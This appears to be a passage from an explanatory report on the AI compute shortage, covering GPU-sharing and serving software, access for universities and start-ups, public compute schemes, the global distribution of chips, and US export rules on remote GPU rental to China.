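If 100 models each receive one request every 27 seconds and each answer takes 17 seconds, about 46 models are active at once. If every active model needs its own GPU, each GPU serves only about two models on average.

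Aegaeon therefore switches models in the middle of an answer. It moves the record of the conversation to the server's ordinary memory, loads another model, writes part of that model's answer, and later returns to the first. Users needn't notice, because a GPU can write faster than they read. If it produces 40 tokens a second for a user who was promised 10 tokens a second, one second of writing gives the user four seconds of text. The GPU can spend the other three seconds on other models and on switching.

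Switching a GPU from one model to another used to take tens of seconds. Aegaeon usually does it in under a second by keeping the weights in ordinary memory, reusing software that is already running, and sometimes loading the next model in advance. It also processes prompts on some GPUs and generates answers on others, so a long answer doesn't delay the start of another user's.

The paper's figure of seven models per GPU comes from tests in which ten GPUs generated answers for up to 70 models. Including the six other GPUs that processed prompts lowers the figure to 4.4. In real use, Aegaeon served 47 models with 213 H20s instead of 1,192, a cut of 82%. GPU utilisation rose to 48%, from between 13% and 34% on the old GPUs.

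Much of the 82% saving probably came from replacing each model's separate reserve of GPUs with a shared one. According to the paper, 28 of the models run on one GPU each and 19 run on four each, so a single copy of every model would need only 104 GPUs. The original 1,192 must therefore have held about 11 copies of each model on average, to cope with busy periods and failures. The method applies mainly to rarely used models. If Alibaba saved 82% of the GPUs serving those models, it would free about 15% of the 30,000.

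Aegaeon's advantage also shrinks when users need very fast answers. When the targets were two seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, it did no better than a system that kept two models in memory.

### Searching several clouds with SkyPilot

Schedulers manage GPUs that an organisation already has, while a broker looks for GPUs in several places and runs the job wherever it can get them. The best-known broker for AI work is SkyPilot, free software that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2022.

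The user writes a short file that lists the GPUs, data and program a job needs. SkyPilot finds the clouds and regions that offer suitable machines, compares their total costs, and requests the cheapest. If that region has no capacity, SkyPilot tries the next. It then installs the program, connects the data, runs the job and can shut the machines down at the end. SkyPilot now works with more than 20 clouds and with Slurm and Kubernetes clusters, so an organisation can use its own GPUs first and rent more only when it needs them.

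A comparison of cloud prices has to include the cost of moving data. Suppose a job needs eight GPUs for 100 hours, and one cloud charges $3.50 per GPU-hour while another charges $2.50. Moving the job to the second cloud saves $800 in GPU charges. If the first cloud charges 9 cents per gigabyte to take data out, moving five terabytes costs $450 and the move is worthwhile. Moving ten terabytes would cost $900, which is more than the saving.

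SkyPilot also manages spot machines. A job regularly saves a checkpoint to storage that other machines can reach. When the cloud takes a machine back, SkyPilot finds another, if necessary in a different region or cloud, and the job continues from its checkpoint. Searching widely helps because one region may have spot machines when another has none, and prices can differ as much as fivefold between regions.

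SkyPilot's launch announcement reported that users had cut the cost of training on GPUs and TPUs to a third. According to Rickard's *Intercloud Brokers*, the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, used SkyPilot's spot machines to fine-tune the 13-billion-weight version for $300. Comparing clouds probably accounts for only a small part of such savings. In 2022, Amazon charged 20% more than Microsoft for the same A100s, according to BigDATAwire (2022), so switching to Microsoft would have saved 17%. Most of the rest presumably came from spot discounts, which depend on clouds having idle GPUs. When spot prices jumped in early 2026, a broker like SkyPilot couldn't have saved nearly as much.

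SkyPilot's developers later worked on jobs with deadlines. Suppose a job needs 60 hours of computing and must finish within 100. It can use spot machines when they are available and wait when they aren't, until the time left is just enough to finish. Then it has to switch to an on-demand machine, which the cloud won't take back. If spot costs $1 an hour and on-demand costs $3, a job that gets 40 hours of spot time costs $100 instead of $180. They also extended SkyPilot to serving models. A service can spread copies of a model over several regions, so that losing one spot machine doesn't take the service down.

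### Serverless GPUs and serving software

With a serverless GPU, the customer supplies a program and pays only while it runs. The provider starts the program when a request arrives and uses the GPU for another customer afterwards. Like on-demand rental, this saves money for customers who need a GPU only part of the time. The main drawback is the delay when a program starts. Loading a 60-gigabyte model at five gigabytes a second takes 12 seconds, which is too long for many chatbots.

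Services that charge per token usually avoid this delay by keeping one model loaded for all their customers. The number of tokens they get from each GPU depends heavily on serving software such as vLLM, an open-source program that also started at Berkeley. Aegaeon uses vLLM to run its models.

vLLM uses continuous batching, in which a waiting request takes over a place in the batch as soon as another answer ends. Older systems started a batch of requests together and took no new ones until the longest answer was finished. If four answers have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, the older method occupies four places for 1,000 rounds, enough to produce 4,000 tokens, but produces only 1,600, so 60% of the capacity is wasted.

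The other technique is to store the records of conversations in small blocks. Suppose an H100 has 20 gigabytes left after loading a model, and each conversation's record takes up a quarter of a megabyte per token. Software that reserves space for the longest allowed conversation, say 8,000 tokens, sets aside two gigabytes for each user and has room for ten users. If the average conversation has only 2,000 tokens, software that adds blocks as needed has room for about 40. The GPU can then serve more users each time it reads the weights, which raises its output.

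For coding agents, SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* recommends sending every request in a conversation to the same copy of the model. If the requests go to different GPUs, each GPU has to process the earlier conversation again. Serving software changes quickly and can improve a chip's results without any change to the chip, so SemiAnalysis repeats its tests when new versions come out.

### Moving work to other chips

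Software can also ease the shortage by letting people use chips that are less in demand. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch. It runs on AMD's GPUs through AMD's ROCm software, which replaces Nvidia's CUDA, and on Google's TPUs through a compiler. The hardest parts to move to another chip are kernels, the small programs that carry out the main calculations. Triton, a programming language from OpenAI, lets engineers write a kernel once and compile it for different chips.

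A program moved to a different chip may run, but slowly. Li and colleagues describe a non-Nvidia chip, which they call XPU-A, with twice the H20's memory and 37% higher 16-bit computing speed. At first it reached only 80% of the H20's performance on generative models, and Alibaba's departments avoided it. One cause of the slowness was a Triton kernel that compiled for XPU-A in a way that made groups of circuits repeat the same calculation instead of dividing it up.

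Alibaba's engineers fixed this and rewrote other kernels. The chip then matched or beat the H20 on the company's Qwen language models, and high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many of the chips. Users had to change only one line of code, but the engineers had to tune the software for that chip and expect to repeat much of the work for image and video models. Over 99% of jobs in the cluster specify a GPU model, so the choice of chip is still far from automatic.

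AI may make porting easier. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes AI-developed training software that runs on both H100s and Huawei's Ascend chips. But its Ascend tests used models with 130 million and one billion weights, so they are weak evidence about training a large model on thousands of chips.

### Training across distant sites

A developer might also combine GPUs in several places to train one model. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, those results come to roughly 200 gigabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits a second takes 16 seconds to send that much data, so if the computation in each step takes ten seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

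DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, has each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If the sites combine changes every 100 steps, or once every 1,000 seconds, the 16-second exchange adds less than 2% to the training time. But every site needs enough GPUs to hold and train a full copy, and the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less effective.

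Reinforcement learning is easier to split across distant sites, because much of the work is generating answers, and the GPUs that do this need only occasional updates to the model's weights. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect used GPUs from contributors in different places to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, starting from an existing model. The training run was far smaller than those of the leading developers. Companies that want to train their largest models across sites tend to pay for much faster connections, as Microsoft has done between its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

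### Whether better software eases the shortage

The main objection to all these methods is that cheaper AI may attract so much extra use that GPUs stay just as scarce. Economists call this extra use a rebound effect. Suppose software doubles the output of every GPU and the price per token halves. If people then use 1.6 times as many tokens as before, the work needs 20% fewer GPUs, but if they use 2.5 times as many, it needs 25% more.

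There is good evidence that other work quickly fills spare capacity. Low-priority jobs take up most of the standby time at Alibaba, and OpenAI's other models took up most of the GPUs freed from Astra in August 2026. But that work has value too. Alibaba's departments got more done with the same chips, even though few GPUs were left idle.

The effect of lower prices on total use is much harder to measure. If better software had caused the whole 39% fall in token prices in November 2026, the 79% rise in use would still have increased the number of GPUs needed by about 9%. But use was already growing quickly, and prices can also fall because of competition or a switch to smaller models, so these figures don't show how much of either change software caused.

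The rebound is probably smaller for Aegaeon. Demand for an obscure model doesn't depend on how many GPUs Alibaba reserves for it, so most of the 979 GPUs that Aegaeon freed could do other work. A university cluster with a fixed group of users might also see shorter queues, at least until those users started more ambitious projects.

GPU rents are a poor test of whether software has helped. Better software can raise rents while lowering the cost of each token, because a GPU-hour that produces more tokens is worth more to the renter. The capacity that software frees, such as a few hours at night on scattered GPUs, is useful for experiments, but a developer that needs 10,000 linked chips for three months still has to find a cluster of that size.

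## Access for universities, small companies and other countries

A research group may be unable to get the GPUs it needs because it lacks money or legal permission, its provider has sold out, or it can't get a large enough cluster of linked chips. Renting solves only some of these problems.

Renting GPUs helps most with small jobs. At October 2026's median advertised price of $3.53 an hour per GPU, eight H100s cost about $20,600 to rent for a month, while a server with eight of them costs around $280,000 to buy. But renting 1,024 H100s for three months would cost about $6 million even at the lower price of completed rentals, which is more than most research grants.

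Customers who can pay may still be unable to get GPUs, as happened when providers sold out in early 2026. A customer who finds 64 GPUs split across eight places can't train a large model on them efficiently, and export rules can stop a customer from renting at any price.

Many American universities charge overhead on cloud services but not on expensive equipment. At an overhead rate of 55%, $100,000 of rented computing uses up $155,000 of a grant.

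### What academic researchers can use

Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Most could use one to eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time. Only 10% had access to H100s, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. The sample was small, and researchers who were short of GPUs may have been more likely to reply.

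In the same paper, Khandelwal and colleagues tested what academics could do with so few chips. The developers of Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion weights, had trained it on 64 A100s in three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal's team timed short training runs and calculated that four A100s could train the same model in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. The reduction came from faster software and from techniques that make better use of memory.

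A small group can therefore train a small model if it has four GPUs to itself for 18 days. Training a model with 100 times as many weights on the same text would take those GPUs about five years, even if the model fitted in their memory.

*The Main Resource Is the Human* (Musser et al., 2023) reports a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, conducted before ChatGPT came out. More of them cited a lack of skilled people as a limit than cited a lack of computing power. Frontier models have become much more expensive to train since then, so researchers might answer differently now.

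*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyses about 500 systems, found that companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Universities and governments may not have lost computing power, but companies added it much faster.

### Public computing schemes

Several governments now give researchers and small companies free or subsidised computing. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot combines time on government supercomputers with contributions from companies, including cloud credits. The European Union has selected 19 "AI factories", centres that offer supercomputer time and technical help. Their largest machine is Jupiter, in Jülich, Germany.

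Britain opened Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol in 2025. India instead subsidises GPUs owned by private cloud companies. Users pay an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour.

The table compares these schemes with the 1.74 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Jupiter and Isambard-AI use the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU and counts as one H100e.

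| Scheme | Chips | H100e | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, government machines at launch | Mixed | 4,000–5,000 | 0.2–0.3% |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200s | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Jupiter | About 24,000 GH200s | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| India's subsidised pool, late 2025 | Over 38,000, mixed | Perhaps 38,000 | 2.2% |

Together the four have roughly 72,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about 4% of OpenAI's fleet or 12% of the fleet Meta planned for 2024. India's figure assumes that its average chip is as fast as an H100.

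These machines can still train serious models if one project gets a whole machine. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Isambard-AI could in principle do that in three weeks. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 31 million GPU-hours, would take it nearly eight months.

But public machines have many users. If 500 projects shared Isambard-AI equally, each would have about 11 GPUs, not many more than the academics in the 2024 survey had. Administrators have to choose between a few large projects and many small ones, and a scheme that spreads its chips widely won't produce a rival to the leading models.

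Much larger public systems are planned. The European Commission wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, and the US Department of Energy has announced Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. If all the chips were as fast as a GB200, each site would have about 250,000 H100e, or 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. OpenAI's fleet could reach 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2026, and each site would then be about 4% of its size.

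### How start-ups get chips

Many start-ups don't need their own GPUs because they can pay to use a model by the token. Those that train models have found several ways to avoid the usual long GPU contracts.

One way for a start-up to get chips is through an investor. In 2023 the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up Andromeda, a cluster of 2,512 H100s for companies they had backed. Another investor, a16z, later reportedly planned a pool of more than 20,000 GPUs. An investor can sign a long contract that a new company couldn't, then pass the chips from one start-up to another. But founders may have to choose an investor for its GPUs.

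Cloud companies also give start-ups credits to attract future customers. Google has offered AI start-ups up to $350,000. At $3.53 an hour, the full amount would pay for about 99,000 GPU-hours, or 11 H100s for a year, though hyperscalers often charge more. Credits make GPUs more affordable, but start-ups can't use them when the GPUs are sold out.

Short-term markets help companies that need many chips for a short time. The San Francisco Compute Company began when its founders wanted a cluster for about a month but could only get one for a year, so they rented it for the year and sublet the remaining months. Its market lets customers buy blocks of time and resell what they don't need. Amazon introduced a similar service in 2023, which at launch let customers book up to 512 GPUs for as long as two weeks.

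Booking 512 GPUs for two weeks at $3.50 an hour costs about $600,000. Reserving them for a year at $2.50 costs $11.2 million.

Start-ups can also share a contract. If ten companies each need 512 GPUs for five weeks a year, they can split the $11.2 million and pay $1.1 million each. The arrangement fails if they all want the chips in the same month, and someone has to cover the rent if a member goes bankrupt. Sharing is easier for universities because they rarely go bankrupt. Several in New York share machines through a consortium called Empire AI.

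### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

The estimate combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Customs records usually give a shipment's value and broad category but not the model of each chip, so analysts need other evidence to estimate its computing power. They must also avoid counting a server twice when it passes through one country on its way to another.

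Other estimates give the United States a similar share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put it at about 75% and China's at 15% in early 2025, but its data covered only the large systems that could be identified.

Epoch AI's separate estimate of ownership gives Chinese companies a much smaller share, just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is about 1 million H100e, not counting smuggled chips. Smuggling could explain much of the difference. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At 1 to 2.5 H100e each, those chips would provide 2 to 6% of the world's AI computing power.

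Customs records sometimes show signs of chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because the records don't show what was in the servers.

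A country's share also doesn't show who can use the chips. A server in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share even if an American company owns it and a Chinese company rents it.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

A Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size from satellite images, using the cooling-equipment method described earlier.

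The site has three zones with almost identical buildings. Those in the north zone have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left them out. Four finished buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of them seemed to be running, partly because coloured blurs in the images suggested that their cooling tower fans were turning.

Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation, to work out which chips were inside. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, which count as 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 older 910Bs. The total is about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

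SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of Horinger's estimated range, Colossus 2 would be eight times as large. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it isn't an unusually small example.

Electricity explains little of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power of the three running buildings at 170 megawatts, enough for about 206,000 H100e if the buildings held GB200s. Horinger has less than half that capacity because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 already has.

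China also has too few chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). If these chips reach the 8-bit speed that Huawei planned for the related 950PR, the cluster will be about as powerful as Horinger is now.

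### American rules on chips and remote rental

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In early 2026, the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200 case by case, on condition that American customers had enough supply.

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could generally rent them in another country, as Epoch AI noted in its work on smuggling. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocked most of these rentals. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on chips (BIS, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

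The rule controls the movement of chips, not their rental. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

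"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, using whichever format gives the highest result:

- H100: 1,979 × 8 = about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips.
- GB300: 15,000 × 4 = about 60,000, so the limit is about 200 chips, or fewer than three racks.

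All such customers of a data centre share the limit, and linked data centres count as one. Chinese companies can still rent enough GPUs for small experiments, but not enough to train a competitive large model.

Data centres that already provided more than this must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The rule is already in force, but the government is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change it.

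Under the rule, sellers now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the United States thinks buyers there might pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent can qualify for an exemption. At the same time, the government formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration had never enforced it.

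### Nvidia's own limit

Two weeks before the rule appeared, the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was telling overseas cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia's sales staff had passed on the condition verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

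The report is probably accurate. Later in November, Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that Nvidia had said it wouldn't sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. It is less clear how Nvidia measures the limit, because the reports variously describe it as a share of services, revenue or GPUs. A cloud company that rents its older, cheaper chips to Chinese customers could pass a test based on revenue but fail one based on GPUs.

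Nvidia's limit is much looser than the government's for a large provider. A neocloud with 10,000 GB300s that rents 4,000 of them to Chinese companies is within Nvidia's limit but at 20 times the government's threshold. CNBC reported, citing only two anonymous sources, that some sellers have since become stricter than both and won't supply a neocloud that rents any of the capacity to Chinese companies.

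### The case for and against the limits

Supporters of the limits argue that computing power is China's main weakness in AI and that Huawei can't make up for it soon. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s are also about three times what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. A ban on sales would achieve much less if the same companies could rent the chips abroad.

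Another argument, from IFP, is that during a shortage each H200 sold to China takes more computing power from the United States than it gives China, because the same factories could make newer chips. The specifications support this. The dies and memory in 250,000 H200s, the number Nvidia had made for China, would be roughly enough for 125,000 B300s. Those would provide about 284,000 H100e instead of 250,000, and much more than that when running AI agents. If factories had spare capacity, though, the argument would no longer hold, because Nvidia could supply both countries.

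Nvidia mainly objects that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds on American technology. Cloud companies have a more immediate complaint, and one told reporters that Nvidia's condition would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

Critics also expect the limits to push Chinese developers towards Huawei, and DeepSeek's planned cluster fits that prediction. But China was already moving that way for its own reasons, and in 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. Huawei also isn't ready to replace Nvidia in other countries. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has postponed its plans to sell AI chips abroad.

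A better objection is that renting gives the United States more control than the alternatives. A cloud provider can monitor a customer and end its access, but nobody outside China can switch off a smuggled server. If the new rule leads Chinese companies to smuggle more, it will lose some of its benefit. American officials are considering ways to check where chips are, but these wouldn't show who is using them remotely.

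The limits also burden buyers with no ties to China. A Malaysian university can now buy 64 B300s only if its supplier gets an American licence, while an American company building a data centre nearby may be exempt. The university can still rent GPUs from that company, so the rule is likely to make the five countries more dependent on American clouds.
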